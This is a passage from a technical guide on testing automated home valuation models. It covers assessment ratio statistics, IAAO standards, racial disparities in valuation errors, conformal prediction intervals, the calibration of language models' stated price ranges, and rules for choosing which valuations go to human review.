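COD = 100 × mean distance of r from median r / median r

The five distances from 0.98 are 0.07, 0, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.08. Their mean is 0.05, and dividing by 0.98 gives a COD of about 5.1. The COD measures uniformity, not accuracy. If the office halved all five estimates, every home would be badly undervalued, but the COD would not change.

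The price-related differential (PRD) compares cheap and expensive homes:

PRD = mean r / (sum of E / sum of P)

The mean ratio is 0.986. The estimates add up to $1.60 million and the prices to $1.65 million, which gives a weighted ratio of about 0.970 and a PRD of about 1.017. A PRD above 1 suggests that the office values cheap homes at a higher percentage of their price than expensive ones. IAAO accepts 0.98 to 1.03. This range extends further above 1 than below it because the mean ratio tends to be too high even when an office treats all homes alike. A few very expensive sales can distort the PRD. The Census Bureau developed it in 1957, according to the Nebraska Tax Equalization and Review Commission.

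The example passes this test, but without exemptions the owner of the cheapest home would pay about 8% more than a fair share of the tax, and the owner of the most expensive home about 7% less.

IAAO considers the coefficient of price-related bias (PRB) more meaningful. It estimates how much the ratio changes when a home's value doubles. The tester calculates two figures for each home and fits a straight line through them:

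y = (r − median r) / median r

x = log₂[½ × (P + E / median r)]

The PRB is the slope of the line. The second formula averages the price with the adjusted estimate because prices are noisy. If two identical homes worth $300,000 sell for $285,000 and $315,000, a perfect model will value both at $300,000 and so seem to overvalue the first and undervalue the second. Averaging reduces this false pattern.

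In the example the PRB is about −0.11, meaning that the ratio falls by 11% each time the value doubles. IAAO's normal range is −0.05 to 0.05, and it considers anything below −0.10 or above 0.10 unacceptable. But it applies these limits to the 95% confidence interval, the range of slopes that fit the data reasonably well. With only five sales, the interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.04, so the tester can't conclude that the office treats cheap homes unfairly. The PRD looked reassuring, but it doesn't mean much with so few sales either.

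The acceptable COD depends on the type of property. The 2013 standard is still in force, according to IAAO's *New draft Ratio Studies standard exposed* (2026), but its draft replacement, IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026), would change many of the acceptable COD ranges.

| Property | COD range, 2013 standard | COD range, May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Houses in older or more varied areas | 5 to 15 | 5 to 15 |
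| Houses in newer or more uniform areas | 5 to 10 | 4 to 10 |
| Rural, seasonal and manufactured homes | 5 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Commercial property | 5 to 20, or 5 to 15 in larger markets | 10 to 25 in general |
| Vacant land | 5 to 25 | 10 to 20 in general, up to 30 in rural areas |

A smaller COD means more uniform values, but there are lower limits because real prices in most markets are too noisy for a very low figure to be believable. A COD under 5 may mean that the office has chased sales or tested an unrepresentative sample. The draft raises most of the lower limits because critics thought 5 was unrealistically low for property other than ordinary houses.

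The draft also introduces the Vertical Equity Indicator as the main test of fairness between cheap and expensive property. It compares the median ratio of the lowest-valued group with that of the highest-valued group, and the difference should be no more than 10% of the overall median. This is not yet settled. IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) for July record plans for a third draft and a consensus that the new indicator should be the preferred measure, with the others still allowed.

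### Which measure suits which decision

A lender should look first at overvaluation. Suppose one model has a median error of 4% but overvalues 50 in every 1,000 homes by more than 20%, while another has a median error of 6% but overvalues only 10 by that much. The second is probably safer to lend against, although the first model's lower median error would be easier for a vendor to advertise.

The threshold for a serious error should also depend on how much of the estimated value the lender advances. If it advances 80%, an estimate 25% too high makes the loan equal to the whole value of the house. If it advances 60%, the estimate would have to be about 67% too high to have the same effect. A lender whose loans are mostly small relative to the value of the houses can therefore accept a less accurate model than one that lends close to its limit.

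The borrower's concern is undervaluation, so a lender that wants to treat applicants well should also report the share of properties undervalued by more than 20%. An investor who owns thousands of loans can tolerate errors that cancel out, but an average error of 3% affects the whole portfolio. For this investor, the signed average and median errors are more useful, and HouseCanary proposes that both should be within 2% of zero.

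For a tax office, uniformity is more important than the overall level of the valuations. If the office undervalues every home by 10% and raises a fixed total, each owner's share of the tax stays the same. The COD and the PRB are the best measures of uniformity, but the office still needs the median ratio because the law may require a particular level. IAAO recommends at least four ratio studies during a revaluation: on existing values, on preliminary new values, on the values in the notices to owners, and on final values after the first informal round of appeals. The last study can show whether the informal appeals have made the values more uniform.

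### Published accuracy figures

Vendors report small errors for recent models. ATTOM (2026), a property data company, claims a median absolute error of 2.9% for the AVM it launched in May, with more than 80% of estimates within 10% of the sale price, based on out-of-sample tests covering ten years of home sales. The announcement doesn't include a hit rate, a separate result for homes not yet listed, or the share of large overvaluations.

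If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, a median of 2.9% would put about 98% of estimates within 10%. ATTOM claims only "more than 80%". Unless the true share is much higher than that, the model is very accurate on most homes but makes far more large errors than a bell curve would predict. A lender choosing a model would want to know which homes have the large errors.

AVMetrics, a company that tests automated valuation models, has advised American regulators to set minimum standards for accuracy, precision and extreme errors together, so that a good score on one can't hide a poor score on another. It also recommends a table showing lenders which model to prefer in each situation. The table is sensible if it comes from a well-designed test, but if the models had access to asking prices during the test, it would favour whichever model followed those prices most closely.

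Tax offices publish more detail than vendors, but they often use simpler valuation methods, and their results measure the whole office rather than the software. The Colorado audit found that homes in Yuma County had a median ratio of 1.00, a COD of 13.47 and a PRB of 0.02, all within IAAO's ranges. The Texas Comptroller's *2025 Appraisal District Ratio Study* (2026) reports a COD of 11.83 for single-family homes in one rural county. That COD is also within IAAO's range, but about 16% of the 177 ratios were more than 25% away from the median, and the owners of those homes could have serious complaints.

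Fairness between cheap and expensive property seems harder to achieve than general uniformity. The 2025 study by the Idaho State Tax Commission (2026) covered 132 groups of property and 28,800 sales. Of those groups, 9.8% failed on the COD and 43.2% on the PRD. Small samples or the weaknesses of the PRD may explain some of those failures, but there are too many to dismiss.

### Testing by neighbourhood, price and race

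A model's average accuracy across a country or city can hide poor results in particular places. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, cite evidence that the accuracy of even the best AVMs varies widely between areas and price levels. Brookings (2023) reports that AVMs are sometimes more accurate than appraisers but perform inconsistently in communities of colour and low-income neighbourhoods.

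Zhu, Neal and Young (2024) measured such differences in Atlanta and Memphis. Their paper, *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, appeared in *Cityscape*, a journal of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). They matched 2018 sales of single-family homes with estimates from a commercial AVM, leaving out sales between connected parties. They then compared neighbourhoods where most households were Black with those where most were White, and excluded neighbourhoods with neither majority.

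The AVM's mean absolute error was 36.3% of the sale price in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 13.8% in majority-White ones. Overvaluations and undervaluations roughly balanced in majority-Black neighbourhoods, so the AVM did not systematically undervalue homes there. Errors there were also smaller in dollars, because the average home was worth about $128,000, compared with $329,000 in majority-White neighbourhoods. A tester who looked only at average signed errors or dollar amounts would have missed the gap in percentage error.

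These mean errors aren't comparable with vendors' median errors. If a house sells for $30,000 after a foreclosure and the estimate was $90,000, the error is 200%, and an error that large raises the mean much more than the median. Such distressed sales made up about 16% of sales in the majority-Black neighbourhoods and 5% in the others. The typical error in each group was probably much lower than the mean.

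Zhu and colleagues then used a regression on about 62,600 sales to estimate how much of the difference other factors could explain. When they controlled only for county, errors were 21.0 percentage points larger in majority-Black neighbourhoods. Adding the home's value cut the gap to 4.8 points. Adding the mix of ages and values in the neighbourhood cut it to 4.0, and adding income, distressed sales, turnover and similar conditions cut it to 3.6. Finally, they added a rating of each property's exterior, produced by software from aerial photographs. Homes in poor condition had errors 4.4 points larger than similar homes in good condition, but the racial gap fell only slightly, to 3.5 points, or about $4,550 on a $130,000 home.

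Which gap matters more depends on the purpose. A lender that wants to know how its model performs for customers in these neighbourhoods should look at the unadjusted figures, 36.3% and 13.8%, because a poor valuation affects an owner just as much if the model also values other cheap homes poorly. The gap adjusted for home value is more useful for finding causes, but the adjustment may remove part of the effect under study because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, past discrimination helped to lower those values.

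The remaining 3.5 points don't prove that race itself affects the estimates. The regression explains only 14% of the variation in errors, and aerial photographs don't show the inside of a home. Because the data broke several assumptions of ordinary regression, the researchers also trained a LightGBM model to predict the AVM's errors. When they changed the neighbourhood label from Black to White and nothing else, the average predicted error fell from 36.2% to 31.2%. They treat this 5.0-point difference as an upper limit. It shows how the label affects their own model's predictions, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. The sales are also eight years old, and some AVMs now use condition data that this one may have lacked.

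A lender can repeat the basic comparison without knowing any borrower's race by matching its test sales to census data. For each kind of neighbourhood, it should calculate the median error, the hit rate and the shares of homes seriously overvalued and undervalued. When it compares price bands, it should not group homes by sale price alone, for the same reason that the PRB uses an average.

Testers should also be careful about relaxing their standards where prices are hard to predict. IAAO's draft would allow a COD of up to 25 for homes in distressed areas, compared with 15 for homes in general. There is a good statistical reason for this, because prices in such areas are noisier. But owners there would have less protection from unequal valuations, and many of them are probably among those least able to afford an unfair tax bill.

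### Extra tests for language models

A language model that estimates prices needs all of these tests, and freezing it takes more care. The tester has to fix the exact version, the instructions, the settings and any documents the model can consult. The model's training text may include old listings and sale prices, so the test should use sales made after its training ended. If the model can search the web, it may find the asking price, so the tester should store its estimates before the homes are listed and log its searches.

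A language model can also give different answers to the same question. To test for this, the tester can submit each of several hundred homes ten times with identical information and measure how much the estimates vary. In the running example, the $320,000 loan is at the lender's 80% limit when the estimate is $400,000. If a second run gives $395,000, the loan is over the limit. The tester should report both the spread in dollars and how often the lending decision changes between runs.

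The test must follow the procedure that the lender will use. The tester should score single answers if the lender plans to ask the model once, and medians if it plans to take the median of five answers. Repetition reduces random variation but can't correct an error that all the runs share, so ten estimates of $400,000 for a house worth $333,000 are still 20% too high.

The next test is to change the prompt. Some changes shouldn't affect the value, such as listing the comparables in a different order, giving the floor area in square metres, or mentioning that the owner hopes for $440,000. Others should, such as an extra bedroom or a leaking roof. The tester has to run each version several times, because a difference of $10,000 between two runs may be ordinary variation. The tester can also check for discrimination by changing the borrower's name to one that suggests a different ethnic background.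 Changing the neighbourhood is less informative, since location itself affects price.

Someone must also check the comparable sales that the model cites. Each should appear in the public records with the same address, price and date, and should have taken place before the valuation date. If 2% of cited sales are false and each valuation cites six, about 11% of valuations will contain at least one false sale, assuming the errors are independent. A false sale matters even when the estimate is accurate, because a reviewer may rely on it when deciding whether to accept the estimate.

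The comparables a model cites may be real sales and still have had little effect on its estimate. To check, the tester can raise the price of the most important comparable by 20% in the prompt and rerun the model several times. If the estimate barely changes, the model probably did not use that sale as described in its explanation, and a reviewer will learn little about whether the estimate is right by checking that explanation.

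## Putting a range on each valuation

A test on past sales measures a model's accuracy across many homes, but a lender needs to know how accurate the estimate is for one home. A model with a median error of 5% might be within 2% for a flat in a block where twenty similar flats sold last year, and 30% out for a converted chapel. The lender can't tell from the estimate alone how large the error is likely to be. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the sale price with a stated probability, such as 90%. Testers can compare that probability with the intervals' coverage, which is the share of sale prices that fall inside them.

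### Noise and ignorance

A range has to allow for noise in the price as well as for what the model doesn't capture about the house. Hjort and colleagues point out in their study of Oslo flats that the price may depend on the weather on the day of the viewing or on auction tactics, which nobody can know in advance.

If the noise and the model's errors are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

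total variance = variance of the model's errors + variance of the price noise

Suppose a model's errors measured against sale prices have a standard deviation of 10%, and sale prices vary randomly around market value with a standard deviation of 5%. The model's errors around market value then have a standard deviation of √(10² − 5²), or about 8.7%. Even if the model estimated market value perfectly, a 90% range for the sale price would extend about 8% on either side of the estimate, assuming the random variation follows a bell curve. An inspection can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the model's errors.

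A range built from sale prices is therefore slightly wider than a range for market value needs to be, so a lender that uses it as one is being cautious.

### Confidence scores and forecast standard deviations

American vendors supply an estimate with a forecast standard deviation, which is a prediction for that one property. *Metrics Matter*, a 2005 article by Gordon, then Freddie Mac's director of collateral modelling, defines it as the expected percentage spread of later sale prices around the estimate. If errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of prices fall within one forecast standard deviation of the estimate, 80% within 1.28 and 90% within 1.65. For the $400,000 house in the running example, a forecast standard deviation of 10% gives a 68% range of $360,000 to $440,000 and a 90% range of $334,000 to $466,000.

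Vendors often show only the 68% range. Nearly a third of prices fall outside it even when the model works as intended, so its lower end isn't a worst case for the lender.

According to Clear Capital's *Definition of FSD (forecast standard deviation)*, most confidence scores are based on the forecast standard deviation, and some vendors subtract it from 100%. In an example on HouseCanary's help page on confidence scores, a forecast standard deviation of 12% becomes a score of 88%. That score isn't a probability, although it looks like one. If the errors follow a bell curve, the property's price has a 68% chance of being within 12% of the estimate and about a 60% chance of being within 10%.

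Companies also define their verbal confidence labels differently. HouseCanary describes its confidence as high when the forecast standard deviation is below 15%. Freddie Mac's *Disclosure of HVE Valuation Data Through the LPA Feedback Certificate* sets the limit for "high" at 13%. A property with a forecast standard deviation of 14% would count as high confidence with HouseCanary and medium with Freddie Mac.

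MISMO, which sets data standards for the American mortgage industry, has introduced a Common Confidence Score to replace vendors' differing formats. Three vendors might previously have scored the same property "92", "B" and "High", according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs* (2025). The new score is the probability that the estimate is within 10% of market value, so a score of 85% means an 85% chance (Chrisman Commentary, *Turning Confidence into Clarity*, 2026). MISMO (2026) finalized the standard in April and named six companies that had implemented it, including Clear Capital and Veros.

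This is an improvement, mainly because a lender can check the scores by collecting recent sales with scores near 85% and counting how many estimates were within 10% of the sale price. A common format doesn't make the scores accurate, and Veros itself stresses that the reliability of the output matters most.

The new score also leaves out the size of the misses. Two houses can both score 85% even if the other 15% of estimates typically miss by 12% for houses like the first and 40% for houses like the second. A MISMO vice president told Inside Mortgage Finance that lenders can use the score in place of the forecast standard deviation, which he considers too complicated for wide adoption. A lender that did so would then have to assume a bell curve to work out a cautious lower value for the house.

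That assumption is also the main weakness of the forecast standard deviation. Large AVM errors seem to be more common than they would be under a bell curve, so a vendor's figures can pass a test at 68% and fail at 90%. Gordon recommends testing several levels. The lender counts how many recent sale prices were within one forecast standard deviation of the estimate, then repeats the count with 1.28 and 1.65 standard deviations. He also warns that some vendors base their scores on the number of nearby properties, or on how well the model fits the sales it trained on, neither of which measures the model's error on new sales.

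### Quantile regression

Quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile of the price instead of the average. For a 90% range, the developer fits one model to the 5th percentile and another to the 95th. The training penalises errors unequally. Write P for the price, q for the prediction and τ for the percentile as a fraction, which is 0.05 for the 5th. The penalty is

τ × (P − q) if P is at least q

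(1 − τ) × (q − P) if P is below q

When a model is trained to predict the 5th percentile, the loss function penalizes a price $10,000 below the prediction 19 times as heavily as a price $10,000 above it. As a result, only about 5% of the training prices fall below the model's predictions.

This method doesn't need a bell curve. The range can be wider for an old house than for a new one, and can extend further below the estimate than above it. But the method assumes that the percentiles learned from the training sales also hold for other sales. A flexible model can fit its training data so closely that its ranges are too narrow for other sales. *On the uncertainty of real estate price predictions* (Bastos and Paquette, 2024) studied 8,249 San Francisco homes that sold between 2020 and 2023. The model's 90% ranges contained only 78% of the prices of homes not used to train it.

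Other versions can be right on average but unreliable in a particular application. *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025) tests a common method that estimates percentiles from many decision trees. With default settings, the method's 80% ranges covered about 80% of outcomes on average, but between 70% and 90% in individual tests.

### Ensembles and Bayesian models

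A developer can measure a valuation's uncertainty by the spread of estimates from an ensemble, a group of models that differ in their training data, method or inputs. If the estimates of 20 models for a house all fall between $390,000 and $410,000, that suggests the valuation doesn't depend much on the developer's choices.

The spread reflects part of the uncertainty in the model and none of the noise in prices. It also misses anything that all the models leave out. If none of the 20 models has data on the rotten porch, they can agree closely on a figure that is far too high. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) combines 63 property-price models, one for every possible selection from six facts, including the building's age, its coordinates and its distance from a railway station. None of the six is floor area or condition, so disagreement among the 63 models can't show how much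 those matter. The paper tests its ranges against actual prices, which is the right test for any ensemble.

A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, such as the value of an extra bedroom, and updates it as sales come in. It then produces a distribution of possible prices for a new house, which can include both random variation in prices and uncertainty about those quantities. This helps where sales are scarce, because the model can use information from similar areas and give a wider range when it has little data. But the range is reliable only if the model's assumptions are sound. If the model assumes that noise follows a bell curve and the real market has many distressed sales, more data will make its estimates look more certain without correcting that mistake.

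### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction builds the range from errors the model has actually made. It works with any AVM, including one whose internal workings the lender can't see. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Train the AVM on one set of sales and freeze it.
2. Use it to value 99 other homes with known sale prices, which it has never seen.
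3. For each home, calculate the error relative to the estimate, |P − E| / E, where E is the estimate.
4. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest.
5. Apply that percentage on both sides of each new estimate.

If the 90th smallest error is 15%, the $400,000 estimate gets a range of $340,000 to $460,000. Accuracy tests usually divide errors by the price, but here the tester divides by the estimate because a new house has no price yet.

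The method uses the 90th smallest of the 99 errors because the new house brings the total to 100. If the new house's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. In that case it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99, and the price falls inside the range. For n sales, the tester takes the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. The tester needs at least nine sales, because with fewer this position is higher than the number of errors.

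This argument assumes that the new sale is interchangeable with the 99 old ones, so that no order of the 100 is more likely than any other. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The argument doesn't assume a bell curve or a good model, because a poor AVM gets wide ranges.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 sales that the tester might have drawn. With any one set, the true coverage could easily be from about 84% to 95%. With 999 sales, it would usually be between 88% and 92%. A lender that calibrates its ranges on a few dozen sales should not treat the stated 90% as exact.

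### Using the range in a lending decision

The $320,000 loan in the running example is within the lender's limit of 80% of the estimated value. But it is 70% of the upper end of the range and 94% of the lower end, so the lender could plausibly have very little protection.

Bastos and Paquette suggest that a bank could use the lower end of a range as its cautious value. A lender loses nothing if the house is worth more than expected, so it may prefer a one-sided bound. To calculate one, the tester keeps the signs of the errors, using (E − P) / E, and again takes the 90th smallest of the 99. If the result is 11%, there is a 90% chance that the price will be at least $356,000, and the loan is about 90% of that amount.

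The lender shouldn't calculate a one-sided bound from a two-sided range by assuming that prices outside the range are split evenly above and below it. If the AVM tends to overvalue homes, most of those prices will be below the range.

How the lender uses the lower bound affects borrowers. If it lends 80% of $356,000, this borrower can get only $284,800, although the best estimate of the house's value hasn't changed. This rule would reduce loans most in places where AVMs make large errors, which in the Atlanta and Memphis data of Zhu and colleagues were majority-Black neighbourhoods. A less severe rule would keep the 80% limit on the estimate and also require the loan to be smaller than the lower bound. The loan in the example would meet both conditions. A lender could also send cases with wide ranges to a person.

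### Unusual homes and thin markets

A method with 90% coverage overall can have much lower coverage for some types of home. Suppose a lender values 900 ordinary houses and 100 unusual ones, and the ranges contain the price for 846 of the ordinary houses and 54 of the unusual ones. Coverage is then 90% overall, but 94% for ordinary houses and 54% for unusual ones.

In the San Francisco study, conformal ranges with 90% coverage overall contained 93% of prices for the smallest third of houses and 85% for the largest third. Selecting properties after calculating the ranges can also make coverage differ from the stated level. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) shows that when an analyst keeps only the homes with high prices, ordinary conformal ranges miss the price far more often than stated. A lender that applies its ranges only to large loans should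 therefore test them on large loans.

No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every kind of home unless it makes assumptions or gives ranges too wide to be useful. Researchers have therefore developed several methods that aim for approximately 90% coverage within groups of homes.

#### Normalised ranges

The simplest conformal method uses errors in dollars, which gives a cottage and a mansion ranges of the same width. Dividing errors by the estimate, as in the running example, is one form of normalisation. A developer can also train a second model to predict the likely size of each error. If it predicts 5% for a flat in a uniform block and 15% for an old farmhouse, and doubling its predictions gives 90% coverage on the calibration sales, the ranges are ±10% and ±30%. How well this works depends on how well the second model recognises difficult homes.

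Conformalised quantile regression starts from a 5th and a 95th percentile instead. For each calibration sale, the tester measures how far the price fell outside this range, or how far inside it was from the nearer end, counted as a negative number. The 90th smallest of 99 results is the amount to add at both ends. If it is negative, the range shrinks. Bastos and Paquette used this method to correct their original ranges:

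| Stated coverage | Coverage before | Median width before | Coverage after | Median width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 26% of price | 70% | 35% of price |
| 80% | 66% | 33% of price | 80% | 45% of price |
| 90% | 78% | 45% of price | 90% | 62% of price |

The correction made the ranges reliable but very wide. For a house that sells for $400,000, a width of 62% is $248,000. A range that wide fairly reflects the uncertainty of a model whose average error is 18%, but lenders won't be able to decide many loans with it.

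#### Local and clustered calibration

Another response is to calibrate each district separately. This works in a large city, but in a village with 12 sales a year, a few odd prices can change the result. Hjort, Williams and Pensar (2024), in *Clustered Conformal Prediction for the Housing Market*, studied this problem with 84,975 Norwegian sales from 2015. Of the 286 municipalities in the data, 167 had fewer than 100 sales, while Oslo had 18,028.

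Calibrating municipalities in groups with similar error distributions, regardless of location, brought coverage in each municipality closer to 90%, on average, than calibrating the whole country together or each municipality separately. The gain was largest where sales were fewest, and between 10 and 20 groups usually worked best. For the biggest cities, separate calibration gave slightly steadier coverage. Grouping neighbouring municipalities worked less well than grouping by error distribution, perhaps because two distant university towns can have more in common than a town and the countryside around it.

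Clustering weakens the coverage guarantee. If the municipalities in a group have different error distributions, coverage in one of them can fall short by as much as the largest difference between those distributions. The tester also has to use some of the calibration sales to form the groups, which leaves fewer to set the width of the ranges.

#### Spatial weighting

Spatially weighted conformal prediction gives nearby sales more influence. In the Oslo study, a calibration sale next door to the home being valued counted as one sale, one 800 metres away as half a sale, and one 1.6 kilometres away as a sixteenth. The method then finds the error that 90% of the sales, weighted this way, do not exceed. It repeats the calculation for every home it values.

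Hjort and colleagues tested the method on 26,362 flats that sold in 2016 and 2017. They divided the sales at random into equal sets for training, calibration and testing, and repeated this 30 times. The AVM had 17 facts about each flat and was within 10% of the price for 71% of them. The researchers combined four ways of measuring the error with four ways of calibrating:

| Measure of the error | Calibration |
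|---|---|
| Error in kroner | All sales count equally |
| Error divided by the estimate | Each city district separately |
| Error divided by its predicted size | Nearer sales count more |
| Distance from a quantile range | Only sales within about 1 km count |

All 16 combinations had close to 90% coverage across the city. Dividing the error by the estimate gave the narrowest ranges, with a median width of about 32% of the price, or roughly ±16%. An earlier study, Hjort's *House Price Prediction with Confidence*, found that quantile methods gave narrower ranges than ordinary split conformal prediction on 29,993 Oslo sales from 2018 and 2019.

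The differences were larger within the city. When the researchers measured coverage by district, calibrating each district separately worked best, as expected, since the test used the same boundaries. When they measured it on a 20 by 20 grid instead, the two methods based on distance were better. The improvement was clearest for errors in kroner and almost absent for the quantile method, which already adapted to local conditions. The researchers concluded that the quantile method was generally the best choice, even without local calibration.

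Spatial weighting is therefore most useful to a lender that buys a finished AVM and can't retrain it to predict percentiles. The evidence comes from flats in one dense city, whereas in the countryside there may be no sales within a kilometre. The company that supplied the data also employed the lead researcher.

### How to judge a set of ranges

A tester should begin with coverage, both overall and by area, price band and type of home. Coverage figures for small groups are imprecise. If true coverage is 90% and a group has 50 test sales, the measured figure will often be anywhere from 82% to 98%. With 500 sales, it will usually be within three percentage points of the true figure.

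Ranges can achieve high coverage and still be useless. If a vendor gave nine homes in ten a range from zero to a billion dollars and the tenth a range one dollar wide, coverage would be about 90%. The tester should therefore also report the median width as a percentage of the price, both overall and for the groups that matter to the lender.

The interval score combines width and coverage, and lower is better. For a 90% range, it equals the width plus 20 times the distance by which the price falls outside. The multiplier is 2 divided by the permitted share of misses, here 0.1. Consider two possible ranges for the $400,000 house:

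| Sale price | Score of $340,000 to $460,000 | Score of $370,000 to $430,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $425,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| $330,000 | $320,000 | $860,000 |

The narrower range scores better if the house sells for $425,000, but much worse if it sells for $330,000. Before averaging the scores over many sales, the tester should divide each one by the home's estimated value so that expensive homes don't dominate the average.

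*Fabric retrofit scenario analysis under uncertainty for an urban housing stock* (2026) shows why coverage alone can't rank models, though it predicts homes' energy and environmental ratings, not their prices. For the environmental rating, one model had higher coverage than another, but its ranges averaged 20.8 points wide against 17.5, and its interval score was worse, at 30.2 against 26.5. A lender might still prefer a valuation model with a worse score if most of its misses were prices above the range, because the score treats prices above and below the range alike.

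### When the market moves

Conformal prediction assumes that new sales resemble the old ones, which stops being true when prices change. Suppose 90% of errors were within 15% when the tester calibrated the ranges. Prices then fall by 10%, but the AVM's estimates stay the same. If errors followed a bell curve centred on zero before the fall, only about 73% of prices are now within the range. About 27% are below it, compared with 5% before, so nearly all the new misses are overvaluations, which hurt a lender.

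Most property studies haven't properly tested whether coverage holds up as the market changes. In Bastos and Paquette's San Francisco data, median prices fell from about $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.38 million in 2023, and coverage stayed at 90%. But they split the sales at random, which largely hides the effect of such changes. The Oslo study also split its sales at random and left changes over time for later work.

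Geerts and colleagues used a conformal method designed for changing data, with LightGBM as the underlying model. Its 90% ranges covered 90.5% of prices in both Flanders and King County, which includes Seattle, but only 85.1% in Beijing, where prices had strong trends that the method didn't fully adjust for.

A lender can respond by recalibrating every month using only recent sales, or by giving recent sales more weight. Both make the ranges adapt faster but leave fewer sales to calibrate on, so the widths become less stable. The software can also widen future ranges slightly after each miss and narrow them by a ninth as much after each hit, which keeps long-run coverage near 90%. But sales take weeks to complete and be recorded, so even this method reacts late to a sudden fall. A lender that expects such a fall should test its loans against lower prices instead of relying on a range calibrated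 in calmer months. Detecting the change early is a separate task for whoever monitors the model.

### Can a language model supply its own range?

A language model will give a range for a house price when asked, but the range may have little to do with the model's actual errors. Geerts and colleagues asked three models for 90% ranges. Coverage was highest for Llama 3.1 70B in Barcelona, where the ranges covered 64% of prices, and lowest for GPT-4o mini in Beijing, where they covered 1.2%. In King County, GPT-4o mini's ranges averaged about $98,000 wide and covered 35.5% of prices, while the LightGBM model's ranges were about $316,000 wide and covered 90.5%.

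Those models are old, but newer ones have had similar trouble with other quantities. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate population statistics such as rates of disease and average salaries. The models' 95% ranges contained the true figure only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but giving a model more time to reason brought no consistent improvement. Some of the misses may be due to the prompt, which asked for a "95% confidence interval". That term often describes only the sampling error in a survey, so some models may have left their own uncertainty out of the range.

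*CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents on data analysis and finds the same weakness in a more recent model. GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges for the size of an effect contained the true value 46% of the time. Across twelve models, 72% of the ranges that missed were centred in about the right place but were too narrow.

Models are not always overconfident, however. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked models to predict the results of economic studies and to give 80% ranges. For five models, the ranges contained the actual result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, close to the target, but for GPT-5.1 the figure was 65.3%. Predictions with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard a result was to predict.

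The different targets may explain part of the contrast. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that models' 99% ranges for rough numerical estimates contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. The paper suggests that models behave as if they consider only the middle of the distribution, which would harm a 99% range more than an 80% one. This can't explain the whole contrast, because the house-price ranges had a target of 90% and did worse than the 99% ranges.

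A range is more useful than a single percentage. If a model is 90% sure that a house is worth $400,000, the percentage doesn't show how close the price has to be for the estimate to count as right. Even on questions with a definite answer, some models' stated confidence is more accurate than others'. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its actual accuracy on the straightforward version of the test and slightly too high when the evidence was harder to find.

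A lender can correct a language model's ranges with the same conformal method it would use for an AVM. Hobor and colleagues did this using only the estimates and ranges that the models returned, although Geerts and colleagues wrote that it requires access to the model's internal workings. Hobor's group divided each error by the width of the model's own range, found the appropriate percentile of these ratios on 30% of the questions, and used it to rescale the ranges for the rest. This raised coverage to close to 95% in most cases. Epstein and colleagues restored 99% coverage with a conformal adjustment, and the average interval score fell by 54%, so the gain in coverage more than made up for the extra width.

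Suppose a language model values the house in the running example at $400,000, with a 90% range of $380,000 to $420,000, which is $40,000 wide. The lender takes 99 recent sales and divides the model's error on each by the width of the range it gave. The 90th smallest ratio is 1.5, so the corrected range is $400,000 plus or minus 1.5 × $40,000, or $340,000 to $460,000. The lender has to repeat the calibration whenever the model or the prompt changes.

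The corrected range will be the right width for individual properties only if the model's original ranges were wider for the ones that are difficult to value. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence rose with their accuracy but changed too little with the difficulty of the task. Models that don't reason before answering stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, which also limits how finely they can distinguish between cases. If a model gives the converted chapel and the ordinary flat ranges of similar width, recalibration can raise overall coverage to 90% and still leave the chapel's range too narrow.

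## Choosing which valuations a person reviews

A wide uncertainty range is one reason to send a valuation to a person. Lenders and tax offices also choose valuations for review by the size of the loan, the type of property, disagreement between models, signs of bad data and complaints from owners. Each criterion catches some serious errors and misses others, so most organisations combine several.

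### Routing rules in use

The simplest rule is to review large loans. American regulators let lenders use an evaluation instead of an appraisal for mortgages of $400,000 or less, a limit they raised in late 2019 and early 2020, according to Valuation Review. The $320,000 loan in the running example is under the limit, although a company that buys the loan may still want an appraisal. A size limit directs reviewers to the loans where a mistake costs the most, but those loans don't necessarily have the least accurate valuations. Zhu and colleagues found larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods, where homes averaged about $128,000, so a $400,000 limit would exempt most loans there.

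A lender can instead choose valuations for review by the width of the prediction interval. The range of $340,000 to $460,000 in the running example is 30% of the estimate, and a lender might review anything wider than 25%. But it makes more sense to review cases in which the range includes values that would lead to a different decision, which width alone doesn't show. The $320,000 loan meets the lender's 80% limit only if the house is worth at least $400,000, and half of the range is below that. A $200,000 loan against the same house would be only 59% of the value at the bottom of the range, so a review would be unlikely to change the decision.

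A second AVM is an easy way to flag valuations for review, because two models that differ by 40% can't both be close to the true value. This works best when the models use different data, because two models that rely on the same faulty record will probably produce similar wrong figures.

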